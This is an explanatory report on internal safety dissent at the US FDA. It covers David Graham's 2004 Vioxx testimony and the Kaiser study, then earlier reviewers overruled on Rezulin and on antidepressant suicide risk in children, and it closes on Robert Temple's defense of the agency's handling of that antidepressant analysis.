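# Internal safety dissent at the FDA and drug-safety whistleblowers

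## Who at the FDA decides what happens to a drug after it is approved?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States and monitors them after approval. Its scientists sometimes disagree about how dangerous an approved drug is. The best-known dispute became public in November 2004, when David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, testified to the Senate Finance Committee about Merck's painkiller Vioxx. Merck had withdrawn the drug a few weeks earlier, after a study linked it to heart attacks. Graham told the senators that the FDA had resisted his findings and that, as it was then organized, it could not prevent another such case.

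In 2004, the FDA office that had approved a drug also decided what to do if the drug later proved harmful. A second, much smaller office studied the harms and gave advice.

Both offices belonged to the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER). The Office of New Drugs had 715 staff in 2005, according to *Drug Safety* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Physicians ran its 17 review divisions, each covering a medical specialty such as cancer or skin disease. The Office of Drug Safety, which became the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology in 2006, had 106 staff. Fewer than half of them worked in the division that looked for harms from drugs on sale. That division's staff were mostly pharmacists, who read reports of suspected side effects, and epidemiologists, who study patterns of illness across populations.

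### From application to approval

*Natural History of a Drug* (2007), part of a study the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, describes the route a new drug takes. A company with a new pill for arthritis pain, for example, sends the FDA's drug center its animal results and a plan for trials before giving the pill to people. The center passes the file to the division of the new-drug office that handles arthritis, whose reviewers have 30 days to block the trials. If they do nothing, the company may start on day 31. It tests the pill in 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, then in dozens to hundreds of patients, and finally in about 600 to 3,000 patients on average. About one in five drugs that enter human testing reaches the market.

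The company now applies for approval with a file of about 200,000 pages. A team of physicians, toxicologists, statisticians and chemists reviews the file and reanalyzes the company's data, whereas European regulators have generally relied on the company's summaries. One member, the primary clinical reviewer, writes up the evidence and recommends for or against approval. The head of the division can approve most drugs, but an active substance new to the US market needs approval from an official one level higher. These officials can approve a drug even if the reviewer recommended against it. The drug-safety office has a small role at this stage. Its staff attend some meetings, answer specific questions and usually join a conference, shortly before approval, about risks to watch.

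If the application is controversial, the division head may take it to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts. The FDA had 16 such committees for human drugs, most of them organized by medical specialty. The company and the agency's staff present their evidence, members of the public comment, and the panel votes. The vote does not bind the FDA, though the agency usually follows it. The new-drug office set the agenda for every committee except the one on drug safety and risk management, which was created in 2002 and answered to the drug-safety office.

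Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies pay fees that fund the review of new drugs, and in exchange the FDA commits to deadlines. By 2004, its target was to decide on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority applications within 6. The median standard review took 20.8 months in 1993 and 11.9 in 2004. Work on drugs already on sale (postmarket work) had no such targets, and the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007) warned that staff might put the tasks with deadlines first.

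In the final days before approval, the reviewers and the company settle the label, the official text on what the drug treats, who should take it and what harm it can do. They also agree on any further studies the company will run after approval. Of the 1,231 such commitments open in early 2006, companies had not yet started 797.

### Why some harms appear late

If the arthritis pill destroys the liver of one user in 20,000, the chance of even one case appearing in trials with 3,000 patients is about 14 percent. Bromfenac, a painkiller sold in the United States for 11 months in 1997 and 1998, caused serious and sometimes fatal liver damage in about one in 20,000 users. To detect the problem before the drug was sold, its maker would have needed some 60,000 trial patients, among whom one would expect three cases and have about a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

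According to the Institute of Medicine, all but the largest trials will miss a harm that affects fewer than about one in 1,000 patients. If two million people then take the drug, a harm at that rate would affect 2,000 of them.

Trials also often exclude people who have other illnesses or take other medicines. They include too few elderly patients, and many end before the effects of long-term use could show. Bigger and longer trials would catch more harms, but patients would wait longer for drugs that help them. A drug's first years on the market are therefore, in effect, a further test.

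### What happens to a report of harm

A doctor who sees liver failure in a patient taking a pill approved a year earlier may report the case to the FDA or to the company that makes the pill. The company must report the case to the FDA within 15 days if the harm is serious and not already on the label. The FDA received 422,889 reports of suspected harm in fiscal year 2004, and about one in twenty came directly from patients or health workers.

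The report goes to two people: the reviewer responsible for the drug in the new-drug office, and a safety evaluator, usually a pharmacist, in the drug-safety office. There were about 25 safety evaluators, and each received 500 to 800 reports a month. If several cases look alike, the evaluator has a safety signal, meaning evidence that a drug may cause a harm but not proof that it does. The evaluator searches the database for similar cases, and an epidemiologist may estimate how often the harm occurs among users and compare that with the rate among people who do not take the drug. They write up their analysis in a report called a consult, and their division director signs it or attaches a memo of disagreement. The division completed about 600 consults in fiscal year 2004. The new-drug office had requested 71 percent of them, and the safety staff had begun 7 percent on their own initiative.

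The consult then goes to the new-drug office. There, the division that approved the drug weighs the danger against the drug's benefits and the alternatives available to patients, and decides whether to act. People in both offices told GAO that the two offices agreed most of the time.

### Three kinds of evidence

When they disagreed, it was often about what the data could prove. Adverse event reports, like the imaginary doctor's, work best for rare and striking conditions. Few people develop Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin disorder, so a cluster of cases among users of one drug stands out. The reports are much weaker evidence when the illness is common. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the reports do not show how many people took the drug without harm, so they cannot yield a true rate. In 2001 drug-safety staff examined reports of heart trouble in Vioxx users and concluded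 that the reports could not establish that the drug was the cause. Many of those users were elderly people with arthritis, a group in which heart attacks are common anyway.

A randomized trial addresses that problem by assigning patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or another treatment. The groups start out alike, apart from chance differences, so a clear difference in harm later probably comes from the drug. Merck ran one such trial to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller, and found more heart attacks among the patients on Vioxx. The FDA did not run trials itself. GAO cited one estimate that a long-term safety trial would cost $3 million to $7 million. The FDA's new contracts for outside safety research came to about $1.1 million a year.

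In an observational study, researchers use the records of ordinary medical care to compare people who took a drug with people who did not. Such studies can cover very large numbers of patients, including the old and sick patients whom trials leave out. Their weakness is that doctors, rather than chance, decided who got which drug. If doctors favor a new pill for frail patients, researchers may blame it for heart attacks that frailty caused. They can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. The drug-safety office worked mainly with adverse event reports and observational studies, while the new-drug office was more familiar with trials.

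Trials and observational studies often report a relative risk, which is the rate of a harm among users of a drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. If 30 of 10,000 people on the arthritis pill have a heart attack within a year, compared with 20 of 10,000 on an older painkiller, the relative risk is 0.003 divided by 0.002, or 1.5. A relative risk of 1 would mean that the two groups had the same rate.

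Acting on that figure requires knowing the size of the sample and how common the harm was to begin with. With so few cases, chance alone could produce the gap, and the usual calculation gives a plausible range for the true ratio of roughly 0.85 to 2.6. If the 1.5 is real, the pill causes one extra heart attack a year for every 1,000 users, or 2,000 among two million. If a drug instead made a one-in-a-million disease twenty times as common, the increase would be far easier to notice but would amount to only 38 extra cases in the same population.

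### What the agency could do, and what it had to ask for

If the new-drug office accepted that the pill was dangerous, it had a range of responses, from mild to severe.

| Action | Effect | The FDA's power in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Alerts doctors and patients to a risk | Could issue one itself |
| Label change | Adds the risk to the official text | Had to negotiate the wording with the company |
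| Boxed warning | Sets the risk in a black box on the label, the most serious warning a prescription drug can carry | Had to negotiate |
| Restricted distribution | Limits who may prescribe, dispense or receive the drug | Had to negotiate once the drug was on sale |
| Withdrawal | Ends sales | Could revoke approval, but rarely did |

Before Congress expanded the FDA's powers in 2007, the agency had limited control over drugs already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the FDA could withdraw a drug's approval but had to frame most other measures as requests. Regulations required a company to update its label once there was reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. However, the FDA could not dictate the wording, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety*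 (2007), and companies often argued hard against what it proposed. The agency also could not order a new safety study of a drug already on sale, except in a few special categories, such as drugs for which it needed data on children.

Before approval, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell its drug and loses sales if there is a delay, so it tends to accept what reviewers ask for. After approval, it has less reason to agree. The agency could still threaten to withdraw the drug, but that threat was weaker when patients depended on it. Between 2000 and early 2006, ten drugs left the US market for safety reasons, all withdrawn by their manufacturers. The most aggressive legal steps, such as seizing a product, also involved the FDA's commissioner and chief lawyer, both political appointees.

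Bextra, another arthritis painkiller, went through most of the sequence in three years. Its label gained a warning about serious skin reactions in 2002. In March 2004 drug-safety staff recommended a boxed warning after finding that the risk of these reactions was 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs, and the new-drug office agreed about five months later. In 2005 the FDA asked the manufacturer to stop selling it.

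Safety staff had reason to press for the stronger measures, because doctors do not always heed a label. Propulsid, a heartburn drug, could disturb the heart's rhythm, and the FDA and the manufacturer repeatedly revised the label to warn of this. Researchers working with the drug-safety office compared prescriptions before and after a 1998 warning and found no significant fall in the share of users who should never have received the drug.

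### Dissent and whistleblowing

In 2004, a safety evaluator who wanted a boxed warning had to persuade the new-drug office, which then had to persuade the company. An evaluator who could not persuade the office could keep arguing inside the agency or raise the concern outside it.

A dissenter objects within the agency, in a memo, at a meeting, by refusing to sign a review, or through a formal procedure for scientific disputes. A dissenter need not accuse anyone, since two competent reviewers can look at the same 30 heart attacks and draw different conclusions. The Institute of Medicine regarded such differences as inevitable when the evidence is incomplete. A whistleblower discloses what he or she believes is wrongdoing or a danger to the public, often to someone outside the chain of command, such as a congressional committee, an inspector general or a reporter. Graham was a dissenter while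 he argued with his managers about Vioxx, and he became a whistleblower when he told the Senate about the danger and his managers' conduct.

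## What did David Graham tell the Senate in 2004, and how had his managers treated his study?

By 2001 the FDA had two reasons to suspect that Vioxx caused heart attacks. The Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of the hearing at which Graham testified, describes both. Before the agency approved the drug in May 1999, its medical reviewer found heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events in 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx and 1 of 412 on a placebo in Merck's six-week trials. These were too few to draw a conclusion, and she wrote that the question needed a larger database. The second reason was Merck's VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with naproxen in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had roughly half the rate of ulcers, bleeding and similar events, but five times the rate of heart attacks, at 0.74 per 100 patients a year against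 0.15 on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Bruce Psaty, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told the senators that even if naproxen worked as well as aspirin, it could explain only a small part of the difference. However, VIGOR tested 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, and most people took 12.5 or 25.

Graham, a physician and epidemiologist with 20 years at the FDA, was the drug-safety office's associate director for science. He worried most about the lower doses of Vioxx, which he estimated made up 80 to 85 percent of use. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) explained that millions of people would take the drug and that heart attacks are common, so the only unknown was how much the drug added to the risk. He reasoned that even a small increase could seriously harm or kill tens of thousands of people.

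### The Kaiser study

To measure the risk, Graham began talks in 2001 with Kaiser Permanente, a California health plan with records of its members' prescriptions and illnesses. His supervisors approved the project, and the FDA helped fund it in August 2001 and again a year later. The first study team included reviewers from the new-drug office. The work took nearly three years.

The researchers used the records of 1.39 million patients, including 26,748 who had taken Vioxx and 40,405 who had taken Celebrex, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, a digest of press reports from October 2004. All the patients had taken some kind of anti-inflammatory painkiller. The team matched each patient who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death with four patients of the same age, sex and region who had not, then compared which drugs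 the two groups had been taking at the time. If Vioxx did not affect the risk of these events, about the same share of each group should have been taking it.

Comparing Vioxx with Celebrex reduced a bias common in observational studies. Celebrex was Vioxx's main competitor, and doctors prescribed both drugs for the same complaints and in the hope that they would be easier on the stomach, so their users were more alike than users of Vioxx and an old, cheap painkiller would have been. The team also adjusted for 23 risk factors for heart disease, but Graham acknowledged to the senators that it had no data on obesity.

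Graham testified that Vioxx, compared with Celebrex, multiplied the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death by 3.7 at high doses (more than 25 milligrams a day) and by 1.5 at lower ones. When *The Lancet* published the study in early 2005, the figures were slightly lower, at 3.58 and 1.47. The plausible range for high doses was 1.27 to 10.11, so a real increase was likely but its size was very uncertain. The range for lower doses was 0.99 to 2.17, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The high-dose result confirmed what VIGOR had already found. The low-dose result was new and mattered to far more patients, but a skeptical reviewer could more easily dismiss it.

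Senator Orrin Hatch asked whether a co-author had been a paid consultant to lawyers suing Merck. Graham replied that the co-author, Wayne Ray of Vanderbilt University, had consulted for Pfizer, the maker of Celebrex. Graham said he had not known this when he invited Ray to join the study, and that its safeguards against bias made the consulting irrelevant.

### August to November 2004

Graham planned to present the results on a poster at a conference in Bordeaux in late August. FDA scientists need their managers' permission, called clearance, before they present or publish work done at the agency. On August 11 he sent his supervisors a draft, which concluded that doctors should not prescribe high-dose Vioxx and patients should not use it.

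The next day Anne Trontell, a manager in the drug-safety office, wrote in an email that this recommendation was "unnecessary and particularly problematic" because the FDA had funded the study. She added that Merck should hear the results before the public so it could prepare for the press. On August 13 John Jenkins, the director of the new-drug office, also objected, calling the conclusion "pretty strong language" given that the FDA was not, to his knowledge, considering such a warning. He proposed a milder sentence saying that the evidence suggested an increased risk and that prescribers should take it into account.

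Graham told Senator Jim Bunning that he had changed his conclusion "to a fair degree" because he thought his managers would otherwise keep him from presenting at all. He was worried enough about the new wording to phone four colleagues around the country and ask whether it still conveyed his message. He then told his supervisors that he could not change it further without compromising what he believed. The poster he took to Bordeaux said that the study and others "cast serious doubt" on the safety of Vioxx above 25 milligrams. It carried a disclaimer that some of its statements were the authors' own and not agency policy.

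In the middle of that same month, the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis.

On September 22 Graham met three officials from the new-drug office and his own two supervisors. By his account they spent an hour criticizing him because his full report was unfinished, although they knew it was due on September 30. The official whose office had approved Vioxx asked why he had thought to study heart attacks when the FDA had already changed the label. A senior manager from the drug-safety office called the study "a scientific rumor". Two days later Graham told his supervisors that they had ambushed him.

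Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, eight days after the meeting. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, testified that Graham's study had played no part in the decision. The company acted on a trial called APPROVe, which tested whether Vioxx prevented colon growths from coming back. Some 2,600 patients took either a placebo or 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, the usual dose and the one Graham had worried about. Heart attacks and strokes occurred at a rate of 1.08 per 100 patients a year on Vioxx and 0.48 on placebo. Graham told the senators that neither he, anyone on his team, nor the safety evaluator responsible for Vioxx had known that the trial existed.

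Graham handed in his report on the day of the withdrawal, and the FDA put it on its website on November 2, the day of the presidential election. *The Lancet* accepted a version for publication after peer review, but managers in the drug-safety office had still not cleared it when Graham testified. The rules on clearance were unclear. Graham told Hatch that one policy gave managers two weeks to respond, while another let an author submit an uncleared paper with a disclaimer. When he had emailed to ask whether any rule forbade him to submit, Trontell consulted the drug center's chief lawyer and replied that the best she could do was ask him to hold off.

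According to minutes of a call between Merck and the FDA, attached to an October 7 email, Merck would critique Graham's paper in a teleconference with the agency. Senator Charles Grassley, the committee's chairman, asked about this at the hearing. The FDA's witness said that she had not been involved, but that Merck knew the drug's studies better than anyone and its scientific assessment would be of interest.

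### Three charges against the agency

Graham used most of his testimony on November 18 to argue that Vioxx was a symptom of wider failures at the FDA, which he blamed on the agency's structure, culture and scientific standards. He estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 139,000 excess cases of heart attack and sudden cardiac death. When a senator asked for names, he listed five other drugs he thought needed urgent scrutiny.

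Graham objected to a structure in which the new-drug office had to judge its own earlier decisions when an approved drug proved harmful. He thought his own managers made this worse because they saw their job as pleasing that office. He gave the example of Lotronex, a drug for irritable bowel syndrome that the FDA was preparing to bring back to the market. He said a drug-safety reviewer had told him that, the day before an advisory committee was to discuss how to do so safely, the head of the office that had approved the drug came to see her and removed material from her presentation. Graham wanted a separate safety office that took no part in approval decisions, since staff who had helped approve a drug would share responsibility for it when something went wrong.

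Graham said that the drug center treated randomized trials as the only evidence worth acting on, saw the companies it regulated as clients, and gave little thought to safety after approval. He told the committee that managers pressed safety staff to take recommendations out of their reports because a written recommendation forced the new-drug office either to follow it or to explain why not. The emails about the poster fit that description. Jenkins said he objected because the conclusion went beyond what the agency planned to do.

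Graham's third charge was that the center treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95 percent certainty that it was not. He also said that his experience was typical, and compared it with that of his colleague Andrew Mosholder, whose report on antidepressants in children the agency had held back earlier that year.

### The FDA's reply

Sandra Kweder, the deputy director and then acting head of the new-drug office, testified for the FDA about the Vioxx label, the evidence on lower doses, and Graham's conduct. She had run the drug-safety office from 1993 to 1995.

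The FDA's handling of the label was the hardest to defend. Merck gave the agency the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label didn't change until April 2002. Kweder agreed that this was much longer than usual, since such a change normally took a few months at most. She said the agency had pursued the change vigorously while gathering more data from Merck's continuing trials. The new text described the heart attacks in VIGOR and advised against long-term use of the 50-milligram dose. It appeared under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". Kweder thought this mattered little, saying that the distinction was not particularly helpful to doctors and that the FDA was about to merge the two sections.

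Graham's more practical complaint was that the change had not affected how often doctors prescribed the high dose. He also believed that a boxed warning would have barred Merck from advertising Vioxx to consumers. Merck had spent $160 million on that advertising in the previous year. Kweder's defense of the wording did not address either point.

Kweder's case was stronger for the lower doses. After VIGOR, the agency had looked at two trials that compared Vioxx with a placebo in elderly people with memory problems, and found no sign of extra heart attacks. There were also very few heart attacks in a three-month trial of some 6,000 people with osteoarthritis. Kweder said Graham's own study confirmed VIGOR at the high dose, but that at the usual dose the risk with Vioxx looked similar to the risk with naproxen and with diclofenac, another older painkiller. In her view, APPROVe was the first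 study to show a difference between Vioxx and a placebo. She noted that Vioxx had a proven advantage for the stomach, which Celebrex had never shown. She also cautioned that Graham's estimate of excess cases came from a mathematical model, not a count of real deaths.

Given how the agency ranked evidence, that was a reasonable reading of what it had in the summer of 2004. But the FDA had been relying on trials that Merck was running for other purposes. Senator John Breaux asked whether the agency had ever required a trial to test Vioxx for heart risk. Kweder answered that heart attacks are hard to miss in any trial, and that there were few ways to design one around them. Her written statement credited the discovery to the agency's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials", referring to APPROVe and similar trials. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who had consulted for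 Merck, told the committee that APPROVe was designed to win approval for another use of Vioxx and that its finding about the heart was lucky for patients.

The FDA's and Graham's accounts of his treatment agree on most of the events but differ on what they meant. According to Kweder's statement, scientists in both offices had questioned the study's design and statistics, which the poster did not explain. They also doubted that the data justified telling doctors never to use the high dose, since the label already advised against taking it for more than five days. Kweder said Graham then "chose to revise his conclusions voluntarily". Steven Galson, the acting director of the drug center, had said much the same in October, when he called the claim that the FDA had silenced Graham "baloney" and said the revision had not changed the thrust of the report.

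The scientific objections may well have been sound, since a finding that high doses are riskier than Celebrex does not show that no patient should ever take them. But "voluntarily" is a generous description of Graham's change, because the director of the new-drug office had suggested new wording and Graham's own managers could refuse clearance. Trontell and Jenkins also cited who had paid for the study and what the agency was planning to say, neither of which had anything to do with the data. Still, Graham's managers did let him go to Bordeaux at the FDA's expense, where he presented a conclusion still far more critical than the one Jenkins had proposed and spoke to the press about it.

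Officials also complained that Graham was slow. Galson said that the agency had waited all summer for the data and that "he missed his deadline". But in Kweder's account, which gives dates, managers asked for a draft within two weeks of Graham's return from France, he asked for September 30 instead, and he delivered it that day. Kweder added that Graham had submitted an abstract of the findings to an American conference in May and did not tell his supervisor until September.

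The FDA defended the delay in publication by saying that its internal review was more rigorous than a journal's. On the eve of the hearing, acting commissioner Lester Crawford described Graham as a maverick who had not followed agency protocols, according to news reports that Grassley read out. Grassley called this an attempt to intimidate a witness. He pointed out that Graham's immediate supervisor had praised the paper as "an excellent study", and that Crawford had met Graham earlier that month, acknowledged a problem with the agency's culture and asked him to help fix it. Galson called the research "junk science", and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, cites a *USA Today* report that he also contacted *The Lancet*'s editors to discredit it.

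Kweder herself did not attack Graham in her testimony. When senators put his broader charges to her, she replied, "That is not the FDA I know", and said the two offices worked closely together every day. Pressed by Senator Max Baucus, she said she had no objection to an independent safety office and thought the idea worth studying. She also described a plan the FDA had announced two weeks earlier, which included a review by the Institute of Medicine and a panel that would have 30 days to consider a dissenting scientist's case.

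### The anonymous calls

In October, while his paper was held up, Graham had asked the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers, for advice because he feared that the FDA would fire him. A few weeks later, the group's legal director, Tom Devine, began to receive calls from anonymous callers who claimed to be whistleblowers too. They told him that Graham's study might involve scientific misconduct. They also called Graham a bully and a demagogue who manipulated Congress and the press and "had to be stopped", as Devine recalled in California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*.

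Devine took the callers seriously at first. He persuaded them to send documents and questioned Graham about the contents. Graham's explanations satisfied him. When Devine asked the callers for more evidence, they had none, and his group took Graham on as a client. Devine said he was certain that the callers were FDA managers. He had recognized telephone numbers and details in their arguments, and when he began to address them by name, they did not correct him. He would not name them publicly because they had approached his group in confidence.

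The FDA acknowledged that an employee had contacted the group but said it had not known of the calls beforehand. It also said it did not condone retaliation and had not stopped Graham from giving his opinion in public, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records*. Grassley asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, to investigate. His letter, in his office's *Grassley Seeks Review by Government Watchdog* (2004), raised the possibility that managers had coordinated the calls and misused government time and property to make them. The inspector general's office said it would consider the request carefully.

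It does not appear to have published any finding, so we still depend on Devine's word for who the callers were. He had good grounds for identifying them, and the FDA's statement supports part of his account, but by then he was also Graham's advocate.

In July 2006 Sen. Chuck Grassley obtained handwritten notes that point to a different contact, between Merck executive Ned Braunstein and FDA official Brian Harvey. *Grassley requests investigation of FDA for conspiring against scientist* (2006), from Grassley's office, quotes the notes, which Braunstein wrote and which are dated October 13. According to them, Harvey suggested "an official rebuttal on Graham" and proposed that Merck give journalists its critique of Graham's work. The notes are only one side's record, and Braunstein may have heard more encouragement than Harvey intended. Still, they are written evidence of a kind that the telephone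 calls never produced. Grassley asked the inspector general for a second investigation, but again no result seems to have been published.

### Graham's later career

Eleven days after the hearing, Grassley wrote to the FDA about allegations that it would fire Graham or force him into another job, according to a trade press report, The Pink Sheet's *Grassley backs FDA “whistleblower”* (2004). The FDA did neither. In February 2005 an advisory committee met to consider Vioxx and similar drugs. Graham's supervisors did not want him to present his findings there, but Crawford, who had criticized him in November, overruled them, according to a Senate Finance Committee statement (2006).

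Graham stayed in the drug-safety office and kept doing the kind of research his managers had disputed. In 2010 he was the lead author of a study of more than 200,000 Medicare patients, which found higher risks of stroke, heart failure and death with the diabetes drug Avandia than with its main rival. In 2015 he led another study, on blood thinners. Like the Kaiser study, both used records of ordinary medical care.

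## Which other FDA reviewers were overruled, and what followed?

Graham told the Senate that his experience was typical of the FDA. Reviewers had been bringing similar complaints to Congress for more than forty years, and many of them worked on drug approvals.

### The complaints of 1960 and 1974

Barbara Moulton, a physician who reviewed drug applications, resigned from the FDA in February 1960. At the time, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. That June she told Estes Kefauver's Senate subcommittee, which was investigating the drug industry, that the FDA was failing to protect patients from dangerous and misleadingly labeled medicines. By her account, companies that disliked her objections went to her superiors, and one superior reproached her for not being polite enough to the industry.

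A few weeks before Moulton charged that FDA officials were too close to drug companies, Henry Welch, the head of the agency's antibiotics division, resigned over the roughly $287,000 he had earned from medical journals that depended on those companies for their income. Moulton later worked for the Federal Trade Commission. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

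Many later critics spoke out while still working at the FDA. In August 1974 a group of medical officers told a joint Senate hearing led by Edward Kennedy that managers rarely questioned a recommendation to approve a drug. They said reviewers who recommended against approval could expect managers to overrule them, take away the file or transfer them. One witness, John Nestor, was a specialist in children's heart disease whom managers had moved out of the division that reviewed heart drugs. His critics said he was almost never willing to approve a drug.

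The FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, investigated the charges and rejected them. He had complained that Congress held hearings on drugs the agency approved but never on drugs it failed to approve. The FDA's parent department also appointed an outside panel, later chaired by the law professor Norman Dorsen, which reported in 1977. The panel found no evidence for the reviewers' claim that the industry controlled the agency, but it largely accepted their account of how the agency had treated them. It concluded that managers had tried to neutralize reviewers they considered too adversarial toward companies, partly by transferring them against their will.

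### Misbin and Rezulin

John Gueriguian, the first FDA physician to review Warner-Lambert's diabetes drug Rezulin, opposed approval in 1996, partly because of signs that it could harm the liver. The company complained about his behavior toward its staff, and FDA managers took him off the review. An advisory committee endorsed the drug without seeing his assessment, and the FDA approved it in January 1997. Reports of liver failure soon followed, and the company selling Rezulin in Britain withdrew it there that December.

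Rezulin stayed on sale in the United States for more than two years longer. FDA officials argued that regular blood tests would catch liver damage in time and that some patients controlled their diabetes better on it than on other drugs. Graham, who was studying the drug for the safety staff, told an advisory committee in March 1999 that the tests offered little protection. The committee still voted 11 to 1 to keep Rezulin available for some patients.

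Robert Misbin, a medical officer in the FDA division that handled diabetes drugs, came to believe that the agency should take Rezulin off the market. When he could not persuade his managers, he took his concerns and some internal emails to members of Congress. The agency began an internal investigation of him, and in March 2000 the journalist David Willman wrote that the FDA had threatened to fire him.

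Warner-Lambert withdrew Rezulin that month at the FDA's request. By then the agency had linked the drug to more than 60 deaths from liver failure. Two newer drugs of the same type, Avandia and Actos, had come on sale and seemed safer for the liver, so there was less reason to tolerate Rezulin's risks than in 1997. Misbin kept his job and was still publishing as an FDA scientist in 2004.

### Mosholder's analysis of antidepressants

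Andrew Mosholder, whose case Graham mentioned to the Senate, was a child psychiatrist. He worked for ten years in the new-drug office's division for psychiatric and neurological drugs before moving to the drug-safety office in early 2003. He and his critics testified under oath in September 2004, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005).

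While still in his old division, Mosholder had noticed that GlaxoSmithKline filed some cases of suicidal thoughts and behavior under "emotional lability" in its trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. The term refers to unstable moods. The division asked for an explanation, and in May 2003 the company sent a new analysis, which showed more suicidal thoughts and behavior among children on Paxil than among those on a placebo. In June the FDA advised doctors not to give Paxil to depressed children. Russell Katz, the division's director, asked the drug-safety office to have Mosholder review the data and examine whether other antidepressants had the same problem.

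GlaxoSmithKline had searched its trial records for fragments such as "overdose", "suic" and "cut". Its staff then judged which events might be suicidal, without knowing whether the patient had received Paxil or the placebo. The FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to do the same, and Mosholder combined the results. His analysis covered eight drugs and about 4,100 children and adolescents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Sat on Report Linking Suicide, Drugs*, which drew on internal documents. It included 108 events that might be related to suicide, 74 among patients on a drug and 34 among those on a placebo. None of the patients had killed themselves.

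Some of these events were minor, so Mosholder based his main result on those that met the legal definition of "serious", which here mostly meant that they were life-threatening or led to a hospital stay. In the depression trials, serious events were 1.9 times as frequent on the drugs as on a placebo, a difference that chance would not easily explain.

Mosholder recommended that the FDA discourage doctors from giving depressed children any antidepressant except Prozac, the only one that had proved effective against depression in children and the one that appeared to carry the least risk. Doctors may legally prescribe drugs off-label, for purposes the FDA has not approved, and pharmacies had filled nearly 11 million antidepressant prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002. Mosholder argued that the FDA should act while it studied the matter further, because more analysis would take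 months and many children would take the drugs in the meantime, according to California Healthline's *FDA Official Admits Agency Withheld Report on Antidepressants and Suicide in Children*, a digest of press reports from April 2004.

Britain's drug regulator, working from much the same data, had reached a similar position on December 10, 2003. It advised against treating depressed patients under 18 with any drug in Prozac's class except Prozac.

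### The February 2004 meeting

Mosholder's managers at first welcomed his work. In September 2003 he presented early results to senior officials, and Katz told him afterward that he had done "a superb job". But the officials also asked whether all the events were really suicidal. When Mosholder's team leader, Mary Willy, proposed that he present his findings on Paxil to outside advisers in October, Katz refused, writing that presenting part of the data in its current state could mislead people.

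The FDA then scheduled an advisory committee meeting for February 2, 2004. According to its public notice, the committee would discuss the results so far, the best way to analyze the data, and whether the agency needed to act. A draft agenda gave Mosholder 45 minutes. On December 18 he showed his colleagues an outline that included the 1.9 figure. On January 6 Katz told him by phone that someone else would present the trial data, because Mosholder's view of them differed from the division's. Six days later the FDA published a new notice postponing any discussion of definitive action until a second meeting in the summer.

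Mosholder still spoke in February, but about reports of harm that doctors and patients had sent to the FDA. The new-drug office wanted him to convert the reports into rates by dividing their number by the number of prescriptions. The drug-safety office considered these rates useless because most cases go unreported and depression itself causes suicidal behavior. Grassley, who was also investigating, told the agency that the rates would have given the public a false sense of security. His letter, in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley questions FDA about information on antidepressants, suicide* (2004), drew on interviews with FDA staff. Mosholder, more cautiously, told the House hearing that the rates were uninformative, but that he understood the new-drug office had wanted them for completeness.

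His managers also had him prepare answers in case the committee asked about his analysis, but nobody did. The Los Angeles Times obtained a draft with italicized notes advising him to make no recommendations and to acknowledge that a more definitive analysis was coming.

Thomas Laughren, a senior member of Katz's division, showed the committee the results of each trial, and many trials had more suicidal events on the drug than on the placebo. Katz mentioned that some reviewers thought the evidence was already sufficient. But the committee did not receive the combined result for serious events or the recommendation based on it. Mosholder thought his presentation would have made the danger more obvious.

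Even without it, the members urged the FDA to strengthen its warnings before the new analysis was finished, as Psychiatric News' *FDA Orders Stricter Suicide Warnings for Antidepressants* (2004) reported. On March 22 the agency asked the makers of ten antidepressants to tell doctors to watch patients closely for worsening depression or suicidal behavior, but said it had not concluded that the drugs caused either.

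For one drug, Effexor, the new text replaced a warning that was more specific to children. In August 2003 its maker, Wyeth, had added a note to the label about hostility and suicidal thoughts in young patients. The FDA had Wyeth replace that note with the new wording, which covered both adults and children. Robert Temple, the drug center's head of medical policy, defended the change by saying the new warning was more prominent.

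### Temple's defense

Temple, who also supervised Katz's division, doubted the cases that went into Mosholder's calculations but did not dispute the calculations themselves. The companies had interpreted the FDA's request differently, and at least one had classified events while knowing which patients were on the drug. Some had counted nearly any self-injury as a suicide attempt, including that of a girl who slapped her own face. Others might have recorded real attempts as accidents. The FDA therefore arranged for specialists at Columbia University to reclassify every event without knowing which treatment each patient had received.

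Mosholder had considered this problem. Random classification errors usually make a real difference between groups harder to see. A slap unrelated to suicide is equally likely in either group, so counting it pulls the two rates closer together. He wrote that the association was "difficult to dismiss" because it appeared despite these limitations.

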